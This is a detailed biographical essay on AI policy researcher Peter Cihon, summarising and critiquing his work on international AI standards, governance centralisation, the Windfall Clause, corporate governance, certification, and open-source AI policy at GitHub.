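# Peter Cihon: from Oxford AI governance research to GitHub and the US government

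## Education, early work and the 2019 report on AI standards

Peter Cihon is an AI policy researcher and a Senior Advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes CAISI as the government's main point of contact for companies that want to test commercial AI systems. Cihon previously led AI and cybersecurity policy at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. Before that, he wrote on AI governance (the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI) as an affiliate of a research group at Oxford.

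The fullest account of Cihon's career, TechCongress' *Peter Cihon*, lists his jobs without dates. It is a short biography on the site of a programme that places technologists in Congress. Other documents give some of the dates. In a Federal Register notice of 8 January, NIST (2026) named him as the contact for a request for information and gave his title as Senior Advisor. That spring he and four others wrote a CAISI report on the security of AI agents, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues' *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026), which is the latest dated evidence that he held the post.

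| Date | Post or work | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Williams College (BA); fieldwork in Myanmar in July | Year of graduation |
| 2018 | University of Cambridge (MPhil in Technology Policy) | Start of the course and date of the degree; the thesis is from 2018 |
| April and July 2019 | Research Affiliate, Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Start and end |
| Undated | Consultant to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute; adviser to the OECD AI Policy Observatory and to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI | All dates |
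| Before January 2026 | Head of AI and cybersecurity policy work, GitHub | Start and end |
| By 8 January 2026 | Senior Advisor, CAISI | Start |

### Myanmar and Cambridge

While at Williams, a liberal arts college in Massachusetts, Cihon wrote a short literature review with Taha Yasseri of the Oxford Internet Institute. In *A biased review of biases in Twitter studies on political collective action*, Cihon and Yasseri (2016) complained that researchers who studied politics through Twitter often failed to use standardised methods, so readers could learn little beyond each individual study, and that they had analysed their data without the social theory needed to interpret it.

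According to TechCongress, Cihon began his career researching internet access in South Asia. The published part of that work comes from Myanmar, and he did it with Helani Galpaya of LIRNEasia, a think tank in Sri Lanka. They studied zero rating, in which a mobile operator lets customers use certain sites without paying for the data. One worry in the net neutrality debate was that people who came online this way would stay inside a "walled garden" of free content. In slides for a 2017 talk at ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, Cihon reported on focus groups with 63 mobile internet users from the Yangon Region and interviews with street vendors and companies. He warned that the sample was not nationally representative. LIRNEasia (2017) released the results that March and listed Mozilla, a Google fellowship programme and the British and Canadian governments' development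 funders as backers.

The findings did not fully support either side of the debate. LIRNEasia's *Myanmar's walled garden has holes, big ones* (2017) reports that most of those who actively used free content also used Google, news sites and other apps, which they often reached by following links out of Facebook. But in Free Basics, Facebook's package of free sites, respondents knew and used only Facebook. Cihon also told Forbes that some people on another free plan did not distinguish Facebook from the rest of the internet, according to a summary of the interview in LIRNEasia's *Forbes Archives*.

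At Cambridge, Cihon turned from studying access to studying rules. His 2018 master's thesis, written with G. Michel-Guitierrez, S. Kee, M. Kleinaltenkamp and T. Voigt, examined how to get more companies to adopt a cybersecurity certification scheme that the European Union was proposing. Certification is an assessment, often by a third party, that a product, person or organisation meets stated criteria. The same year he published an essay through Typhoon Consulting, "Regulatory Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Global Governance". His 2019 report, *Standards for AI Governance*, cites that essay and begins with a worry it raised, that governments may create a global patchwork of rules as each tries to attract AI research to its own country (Cihon, 2019).

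### FHI, GovAI and the status of affiliate

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied large long-run risks to humanity, including those from advanced AI, until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was part of FHI when Cihon was there and later became independent. GovAI's 2018 research agenda, by Allan Dafoe, covered what AI can technically do, the politics among firms and governments, and what an ideal system of governance might look like.

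Cihon signed the report as a Research Affiliate, usually a looser tie than a staff post. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Dafoe, Jade Leung, Jeffrey Ding and several others for comments, and Markus Anderljung especially for helping him put his ideas into writing. He also takes responsibility for all errors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside charity, funded the work.

### The case for using bodies that already exist

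An international standard is a nominally voluntary technical or management rule that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). ISO's definition, which appears in NIST's March 2026 slides *The International AI Standards Landscape*, requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. A guideline that a government agency writes by itself does not meet that definition.

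Cihon argues that countries are competing for AI industry and may loosen oversight to attract it, a problem no country can fix alone. In his view, a new global agency might suit the task, but campaigners tend to get further by working through institutions that states already accept, such as the standards bodies. He notes that ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987, which has published some 3,000 standards, and that Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Tencent all follow ISO rules on data security. The bodies' drafting procedure favours technical experts and aims for consensus, which does not require unanimity. A lab that publicly commits to a standard also tells its rivals something about how it works without publishing its research, and Cihon hopes this will build trust between competitors.

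Two steps in the argument are weaker than the rest. Cihon concedes in a footnote that researchers rarely observe regulatory races to the bottom, because policy and corporate investment both move slowly. He thinks the stakes in AI make that inertia less likely, which may be right but is a guess. He also accepts that standards make an industry more efficient, and that some people in the field fear anything that speeds up AI. He replies that safety standards and greater trust would offset this effect, but that depends on somebody enforcing the safety standards.

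### Network and enforced standards

Cihon therefore sorts standards by the incentive to comply, a distinction he takes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. With some standards, everyone gains by following the same one. A phone that can call all other phones is more useful than one that can call only its own model, so once the standard exists, nobody has much reason to break it. Game theorists call this situation a coordination game, and Cihon calls this kind of standard a network standard.

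Pollution limits are different, because a firm that ignores one saves money while its neighbours suffer the harm. Each firm does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all complied, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agreeing on the text of a standard is therefore not enough. An institution has to reward compliance or punish violations, and Cihon calls standards of this kind enforced standards. He then divides both kinds into standards for products and standards for management processes.

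| | Product | Management process |
|---|---|---|
| Network standard | Protocols for Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| Enforced standard | Forest Stewardship Council label for sustainably sourced paper | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

Firms can be certified for both network and enforced standards. A firm may get a certificate for a network standard to show customers that it fits into their supply chain. Certification for an enforced standard is more demanding because the audit has to stop the firm from cheating. By January 2019 Cihon could place AI projects in all four cells. One was an IEEE draft on fail-safe design, which was to include procedures for testing and certifying that an autonomous system fails safely.

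### How a voluntary rule becomes binding

ISO has no power to fine anybody. Cihon's answer is that other institutions do, and that they already lean on its standards.

Cihon begins with trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member states to use international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist. The obligation covers existing laws as well as new ones, so a new ISO standard can expose an older national regulation to challenge. Cihon acknowledges that this pressure on governments is weak. Few disputes have succeeded, and his 2015 figures show 6 disputes compared with about 25,000 notices of national measures. A government can also avoid the obligation by not regulating, or by citing an urgent problem of safety, health, the environment or national security. The agreement applies only to products and related processes, and legal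 scholars disagree on whether it covers purely digital goods.

National law and public purchasing look like more solid ways to enforce standards. Countries including Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea cite international standards in their regulations, which can make those standards compulsory. EU member states must draw on European or international standards, where they exist, when they buy goods and services. In the US Department of Defense, a project manager who wants to use a standard cites it in the request for proposals, writes it into the contract and then judges the contractor's work against it.

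Multinational companies can spread a rule to other countries. If one large market makes a standard compulsory, a company may find it cheaper to comply everywhere. It then has a motive to lobby other governments for the same law, so that local rivals bear the same cost. DuPont did this when it pushed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them.

Cihon's argument relies heavily on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, because it spread widely despite being expensive for firms. A firm sets up a system for managing its environmental footprint, submits to regular and intensive audits, and gets a certificate that improves its standing with regulators. In 2017 there were over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, and the process could cost more than $100,000 per facility. The standard was notable for reaching middling firms that had never marketed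 themselves on their environmental record. Yet Cihon writes that it has plainly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he tells readers to expect no more of AI standards. One could add that the number of certificates measures how many organisations run the management process, and is weak evidence of how much less they pollute. An AI equivalent could likewise lead hundreds of labs to adopt audited safety procedures without showing how safe their models are.

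### The gap in basic research

All these pressures are weaker for standards that cover work further from a sale. A car maker can refuse an uncertified component, but an early research experiment has no customer to demand certification. Cihon concludes that an enforced standard for safety in basic research is "unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community". He adds that standards for fundamental research approaches have no precedent. The trade agreement does not help with research standards either. This gap matters because part of the danger that motivates the report is that labs will cut corners while they are still developing advanced systems.

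Cihon sketches a possible series of standards, starting with a checklist for researchers. Before an experiment, they would write down a precise specification, the measures they had taken to make the system robust, and their methods of assurance. Later standards would define high-risk projects, match safety practices to each level of risk, and set out how to monitor and certify labs, perhaps by tracking their use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. A separate standard would set out how to measure what AI systems can do, much as ISO's greenhouse gas standards do for emissions in support of the Paris Agreement.

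The report ends in four recommendations:

1. Leading AI labs should learn how standards bodies work, in-house or through partner organisations. Cihon thought the field had the expertise and the money to influence standards but lacked timely information and knowledge of the institutions.
2. AI researchers should join the work under way, through IEEE's working groups or the national committees that feed SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. They can also write a standard on their own and hand it to an international body later.
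3. Researchers should study what AI standards ought to contain and how standards spread in practice.
4. Labs and the wider field should use standards to build a culture of safety, for instance with a checklist inside a software package that a researcher must complete before she can train a model.

As an example of the handover route, Cihon cites Microsoft, which got ISO to approve its Open XML document format after placing its experts on several national committees. He offers this as evidence of what one motivated company can achieve, though it could also be used to support scepticism about standards bodies.

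In July 2019 Cihon restated the case in an essay for the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*, where he called standards an agile tool. He contrasted the OECD's privacy principles, which took nearly 40 years to acquire legal force, with standards, which normally take no more than four years to publish. He also described how China and the United States fought over the leadership of SC 42 and settled on an American secretariat, a chair who was a US employee of Huawei, and a first meeting in Beijing.

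Four years has proved slow for AI. NIST lists "trailing the technology" among the traits that set AI standards apart. It is piloting a process in which it writes first drafts itself and takes public comment, because people in the field want some standards as soon as possible. In 2019, Cihon found SC 42's projects few and preliminary. SC 42 now has dozens of standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 and its companions often seen as the flagship.

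### Were the labs absent, and are they still?

In 2019, Cihon complained that leading AI organisations which shared his concerns were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. His evidence was a little more mixed. Google and Microsoft sat on the US committee that contributes to SC 42, but no leading lab sat on the British one. He also reported that IEEE had very few volunteers from such organisations, based on his observation of one working group and an interview with the chair of another.

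The complaint no longer holds in general. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sat on a panel with US officials to discuss standards for AI agents, systems that can plan and take actions through software tools with limited human direction. According to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anthropic had built a protocol that connects models to data and tools, Google DeepMind had built one that lets agents communicate with each other, and OpenAI had built one for purchases. xAI's representative said his competitors' protocols had sped up his company's work. In Cihon's scheme, these protocols are network standards for products, the kind he expected companies to produce without an outside push. The companies also wrote them outside ISO and IEC.

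Safety is the better test, but the evidence there is less clear. The draft programme for a July 2026 conference, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), includes a panel on a "newly approved framework" for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems, which draws on risk management processes that leading developers had published. It lists the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of those developers, as moderator and a Microsoft standards director as a panellist. This comes close to Cihon's second recommendation, in which labs develop a practice first and a wider body then adopts it. However, speaking on a conference panel does not show that someone sits on a drafting committee, and nothing in the programme suggests that anyone will enforce the framework.

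The labs have since made their largest joint commitment elsewhere, in a White House accord on AI safety practices that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Director of National Intelligence may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). In 2019 Cihon had argued that international bodies offer more reach and legitimacy than closed self-regulation. An organisation made up of the six signatories would put the labs at the centre of standards work, but it would be an American body, and its rules would not obviously have the trade-law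 status of ISO standards.

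## Research with co-authors on institutions, profits and companies

In his 2019 report, Cihon preferred existing standards bodies to a new global agency for AI, mainly because states already accepted them. He looked at that choice more closely in 2020 with two co-authors. By mid-2021 he had also helped write a proposal for sharing AI profits and two papers on how outsiders can hold AI developers to account. Two of his co-authors on this work, Matthijs Maas and Cullen O'Keefe, had commented on the 2019 report.

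### One central body or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) asks what the record of earlier international institutions suggests about putting AI under a single institution. Maas worked at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty and at GovAI, and Luke Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In 2019 all three had joined four other researchers in calling for specialised, centralised intergovernmental agencies to coordinate AI policy, in a submission to a UN panel, but a year later they were less sure. They contributed equally to the 2020 paper and chose the order of their names at random.

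Governments were facing the same question at the time. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 and negotiations moved to the OECD. The authors treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

The first argument for a single body is that it would have more power. WTO members accept common principles, such as treating all other members equally, and negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its agreements have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse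 gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a fix. Taking part in one body is also cheaper than taking part in many. Each extra agreement brings its own meetings, reports and secretariat, which poorer states and campaign groups struggle to cover. Cihon and colleagues saw the same burden appearing in AI.

But large institutions are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, but in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. AI talks could be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and private companies hold much of the expertise.

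A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. The states that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist global rules, so negotiators of AI rules would probably face the same choice. These states might sign at least some treaties if each one were separate and covered a narrower subject.

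Forum shopping and coordination could also favour either arrangement. When several bodies cover an issue, states and campaigners can shop for the one that suits them. Rich countries did this to move intellectual property rules out of a UN trade forum and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a slow forum, and they won a ban in a new one. Separate bodies can learn to coordinate without a central authority, as when an earlier trade agreement and many regional treaties grew into the WTO, but that took decades.

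The authors warn mainly against a badly designed central institution, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". International bodies are hard to reform. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty changing its procedures in the 1990s. A weak body can block better ones if it survives, and discredit later proposals if it fails in public. Separate institutions are less exposed, since all of them would have to fail at once. The authors suggest protections such as regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which an arrangement lapses unless its members renew it.

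The historical evidence is limited, as Cihon and his colleagues partly acknowledge. The WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank all had American support, and may owe their power to that rather than to their structure. With so few large institutions to compare, it is hard to tell how much centralisation itself contributed. The paper cautiously concludes that a well-designed body with a coherent set of issues could be worth having, but that fragmentation would persist for now and should be monitored. Cihon and his colleagues proposed tracking whether the various bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. They suggested that the OECD AI Policy Observatory, which Cihon has advised, or a UN coordinating board could review the results.

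In December 2020 the three published a journal article on the same question, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), in *Global Policy*. They kept both recommendations and applied the trade-offs to high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their approach was still uncommon in March 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that few analysts had explicitly treated AI governance as a "regime complex", the scholarly term for overlapping institutions that deal with one issue.

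### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI report, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Companies could bind themselves by contract, without the agreement between governments that a treaty requires. Cihon wrote the report with Cullen O'Keefe, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, and all six gave GovAI as their affiliation. The host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* introduced O'Keefe as the lead author. Cihon is listed second on the report and third on a shorter conference version, but this does not show which parts he wrote. OpenAI was one of several funders, and the report cites its "capped-profit" structure, which limited what early investors could earn, as a precedent.

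The report starts from the possibility that AI will replace a large share of human labour while most of the gains go to the shareholders of a few companies. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this unlikely but plausible enough to prepare for. They define a windfall relative to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year, because a sum that is enormous today may be ordinary in a much larger economy. Their indicative threshold is an annual profit of at least 1% of GWP, which they found no company had ever reached. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of GWP.

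The payments follow brackets, like an income tax, so that a company always keeps more when it earns more. Small payments begin before the threshold to test the system and show that the company means to comply. The authors stress that their schedule is only an illustration. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

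| Part of the profit, as a share of GWP | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5 trillion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit, on top of its taxes.

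One legal objection is that directors must act in the interests of the corporation and can't just give its money away. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allow charitable gifts but expect them to be reasonable. They use the tax rules as a guide, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. A company well above the threshold would owe more than 10% of its taxable income.

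O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing. Suppose a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe the same amount every year. After discounting future payments at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1, the more usual way to apply a 10% rate, would raise the figure to about $1.1 billion, which does not change the argument much. They compare the clause to stock options, such as those Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which look absurd in hindsight but were reasonable at the time. Investors had valued the company at $100 million that year, and he later made over $5.3 billion from the options before tax.

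This defence gets weaker with time. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 10%, the expected cost rises tenfold, so the companies most likely to trigger the clause will find it hardest to justify to their shareholders. "The Windfall Clause" acknowledges this problem and calls the project time-sensitive. It also suggests that signing brings a company benefits such as goodwill, easier recruitment and less risk that a government will seize its assets, but admits that whether firms would sign is an empirical question.

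A company might also sign and then try to escape. The authors have answers to three such tricks:

- If it moves profits to a subsidiary, the clause can count the earnings of the whole corporate group.
- If it pays the profits out as dividends first, it breaks the law, because dividends have to come from what remains after a company's liabilities.
- If it sells its AI assets to a company that has not signed, the sale price counts as profit and the clause applies to that.

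They expect other loopholes remain. All three answers also assume that a court can enforce a contract against a company of unprecedented wealth. In the conference version of *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that the clause probably can't by itself solve the problem of a company that deliberately ignores its commitments.

Cihon and his co-authors accept that taxing the profits might be better overall. But a clause needs only individual companies to agree, while tax reform needs political majorities. A clause can also send money across borders, whereas taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. In the full report, they write that they are not very confident anyone should adopt the clause, and present it as an idea worth investigating.

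Other researchers have studied the windfall clause. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Mueller and Harack examined whether companies would join and treated the clause as a way to make the development of powerful AI safer, a different purpose from sharing money. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents it as a middle way to spread AI profits, in case taxes are inadequate when a few labs hold a monopoly.

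### Who can influence an AI company

The Windfall Clause depends on companies volunteering. In 2021 Cihon published two papers with Jonas Schuett and Seth Baum on what managers, workers and outsiders can do about companies that don't. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and had commented on the first centralisation paper. The institute draws on risk models and on lessons from climate change and nuclear weapons, according to GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page. In 2020 its researchers surveyed 72 projects that aimed to build AI with general abilities. Schuett was a legal scholar at the Legal Priorities Project in Massachusetts. He is now listed as Jonas Freund and leads the risk management team at GovAI, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page.

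TechCongress lists Cihon as a former consultant to GCRI without describing the work. The corporate governance paper was probably part of that work. He gave his affiliation on the paper as independent consultant, and Baum raised the funding from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation. The three authors shared the conception, research, analysis and writing.

In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), Cihon, Schuett and Baum surveyed who can change how a company develops and uses AI. They believed it was the first such survey. They identified nine types of actor, three inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six outside it (partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments).

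Their clearest example of several groups acting together is Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used AI to classify drone video. In 2018 somebody, probably a Google worker, told the news site Gizmodo that Google was taking part. The report made it safer for other employees to speak, and more than 3,000 of them signed an open letter against the work. Google's management then announced it would leave the project and publish principles for future defence work. The authors attribute the workers' influence partly to the shortage of AI talent, since managers listen to people they can't easily replace. They expected that influence to fade if the supply of skilled workers caught up with demand.

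The same tactics failed elsewhere that year. Microsoft kept bidding for a military cloud computing contract after employees asked it to withdraw. About 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter against using AI for oil extraction, and a shareholder resolution made the same demand, but Amazon carried on. Hundreds of employees had also asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police, but it refused, and shareholder resolutions in 2019 and 2020 failed. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped such sales, within a short time of each other, only during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Earlier research and nonprofit campaigns may have contributed, as Cihon and his co-authors suggest, but their effect can't be separated from that of the protests in this case.

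The authors call their cases partly a convenience sample and do not rank the nine actors by effectiveness, so the paper is more useful as a list of options than as advice on which one to choose. Its account of why companies matter wrongly states that corporate researchers published over 50% more AI papers than academics in the United States in 2018. Academics publish substantially more, according to a correction in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, GCRI's summary of the paper.

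By the time the paper appeared in July 2021, Cihon had joined GitHub, a subsidiary of one of the companies he had studied. The authors disclosed this and said they had researched and drafted the paper before he started there. In a summary that August, Schuett (2021) described himself as a policy research intern at DeepMind, a Google company.

### Certification and what outsiders can't see

Workers at Google could object to Project Maven because they found out about it. Customers and regulators usually know much less than a company's workers do about how it builds its systems. The other 2021 paper is about using certification to inform them. Its second author, Moritz Kleinaltenkamp of the Hertie School in Berlin, had worked with Cihon at Cambridge on the 2018 group project about cybersecurity certification.

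*AI Certification* (2021), by Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, starts from information asymmetry, in which a seller knows more than a buyer. The paper distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect some qualities, such as bias against a group of users, but only after many observations or at great expense. They can't detect others, such as whether the developers tested a system thoroughly before release, without inside information. The paper calls these Potemkin attributes, after the fake villages of Russian legend. An independent assessor with access to the company can check both kinds. Companies then have a reason to behave better, because they get credit for good conduct and risk exposure for bad conduct.

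Certification can fail in two ways. A company may get a certificate without meeting its requirements, which is more likely when assessors rely on the company's own documents or visit only once. Or it may follow every rule and still not achieve the certificate's purpose, because the rules are wrong. For instance, a requirement to use a certain dataset with good demographic coverage would keep developers from switching when a better one became available.

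In the paper, Cihon and colleagues go beyond counts of certificates for ISO 14001, the environmental standard that was central to Cihon's 2019 report. They cite studies which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with these practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, which could arise because cleaner companies are more willing to apply for certification.

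The authors then used public documents and three interviews to review seven AI programmes and proposals: a European Commission plan, a quality mark from IEEE, a Maltese government scheme, a proposal by Australia's Chief Scientist, an executive course at Queen's University in Canada, Finland's public course Elements of AI, and a Danish label for data security. They rated each type of programme on how practical it was and how well it avoided the two failures.

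| Type of certification | Programmes | Feasibility | Certificate matches practice | Rules serve the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers certify their own systems | European Commission (low-risk uses) | High | Low | Medium |
| Third party certifies systems | European Commission (high-risk uses), IEEE, Malta, Australia | Medium | High | Medium |
| Third party certifies individuals | Queen's University, Finland | Medium | Low | Low |
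| Third party certifies organisations | Australia, Denmark | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgments, and one is inconsistent. For third-party certification of systems, the match with practice is "high" in the paper's table but "medium" in the text. More importantly, there was almost no performance to judge. Malta's scheme had received no applications, the Queen's course had not yet run, and the European, Australian, IEEE and Danish programmes were still planned or in development. Only the Finnish course, which teaches the public the basics of AI, was operating at scale, with over 500,000 people signed up.

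Cihon and his co-authors doubted that certification could work for AI systems that match or exceed human intelligence in many domains, since people might be unable to make the corrections an assessor recommended. Certification would then have to happen earlier, while humans were still in control. The authors suggested that review boards could certify AI research, much as universities already do for experiments on human subjects. This would extend certification to basic research, where Cihon had found in 2019 that enforced standards were least likely to develop.

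They also noticed that no existing programme certified the process developers use to build AI. They thought early work at ISO on a management standard might eventually fill the gap. ISO and IEC have since published that standard as ISO/IEC 42001, and organisations can now get certified against it.

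## Policy work and research at GitHub

Cihon was probably working at GitHub by November 2020, some months before his papers on certification and corporate governance came out. The oldest post GitHub lists under his name is about the site's own policies, and it appears among posts from about that month on the page for GitHub's *Update on an employee matter*. His newest post is from July 2024. He had left by January 2026, when NIST named him as a CAISI adviser, but neither GitHub nor TechCongress says when he joined or left. The only dated job title is Senior Policy Manager, which he used when he signed a GitHub (2024) filing to a US government agency in March 2024. Mike Linksvayer, the vice president of developer policy, signed above him.

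GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had more than 100 million developers in 2024. Its paper *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) reports about 1.6 million repositories (project folders) with AI components. The company's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley, works with lawmakers on behalf of open source developers, according to Tech Brew's *How big new AI regulatory pushes could affect open source*. GitHub also has a business interest in the outcome. If a law treated a model in a public repository as a product on the market, the model's volunteer author could face the duties of a manufacturer, and GitHub could face those of a distributor.

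Cihon has also advised the OECD's AI observatory and a UN body that advised the Secretary-General on AI. GitHub contributed to the observatory's research in 2020, according to GitHub's *Fighting for developers* (2021), and in 2024 it was supplying the OECD with data on AI development. Cihon's advice to the observatory may have been connected with GitHub's contributions, but TechCongress gives no details of his advice to either body.

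### Open source and the EU AI Act

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. In GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI*, Cihon used "open source AI" to mean AI whose code and other components are available as well as its weights, under terms that let anyone inspect, modify, share and use them for any purpose. Some popular models that people call open source do not meet this definition, because their licences forbid certain commercial uses or use by competitors.

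The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act covered high-risk AI systems that a provider put on the market or into service. It did not cover a model posted online until somebody built it into such a system. In 2023 the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. Parliament's text exempted open source components that were not supplied commercially, but appeared to exclude foundation models from that exemption.

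These rules prompted six organisations to publish a joint paper on 26 July 2023, according to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). The six were GitHub, Open Future, Creative Commons, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and EleutherAI and LAION, two research groups that build open models and datasets. Cihon announced the paper in GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. The paper names only the organisations, so it is unclear what part he played in writing it.

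The coalition argued that Parliament seemed to have large commercial services in mind. Volunteers would struggle to run the required quality management system, which presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. They usually train models on other people's computers, and only the owners can measure the energy used. Parliament also wanted providers to keep documentation for ten years, and it was unclear who would do that in an informal group. EleutherAI was an informal group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

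Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub and others' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* contains five requests:

1. Define "AI component", a term that Parliament had left unexplained.
2. Make clear that developing open source components together and posting them in public repositories does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Create an AI Office, as Parliament proposed, and have it work with open source developers.
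4. Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions, for instance through public demos.
5. Make the requirements for foundation models proportionate to how people develop and use them.

Under the fifth request, all foundation models on the market or in service would have to meet basic requirements on transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold set by the AI Office.

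The final Act also has tiers. Providers of open source general-purpose models are exempt from some obligations unless their models pose systemic risk, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. These obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* welcomes the compromise for its targeted exemptions. The result is fairly close to what the coalition wanted, but neither account credits the joint paper for it. After the Act passed, McKinley told Tech Brew that it "remains to be seen" whether the law does enough for open source, since much of the detail was still unwritten.

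### The test of marginal risk

The European dispute was mostly about the burden on developers, while in the United States the question was how dangerous open weights are. In February 2024 Cihon and 24 co-authors published a paper on how to assess that danger. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes a six-step test of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, web search or older software. For instance, an open language model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is already online. Several of Cihon's co-authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

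The authors worked through two kinds of misuse to show how the test can give different answers:

| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target public figures and people they know |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already exist |
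| Existing defences | Layered security, patches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images and documented harm; non-experts can now make them easily |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since many models run on a laptop, but platforms can act against specialised models and the images themselves |
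| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

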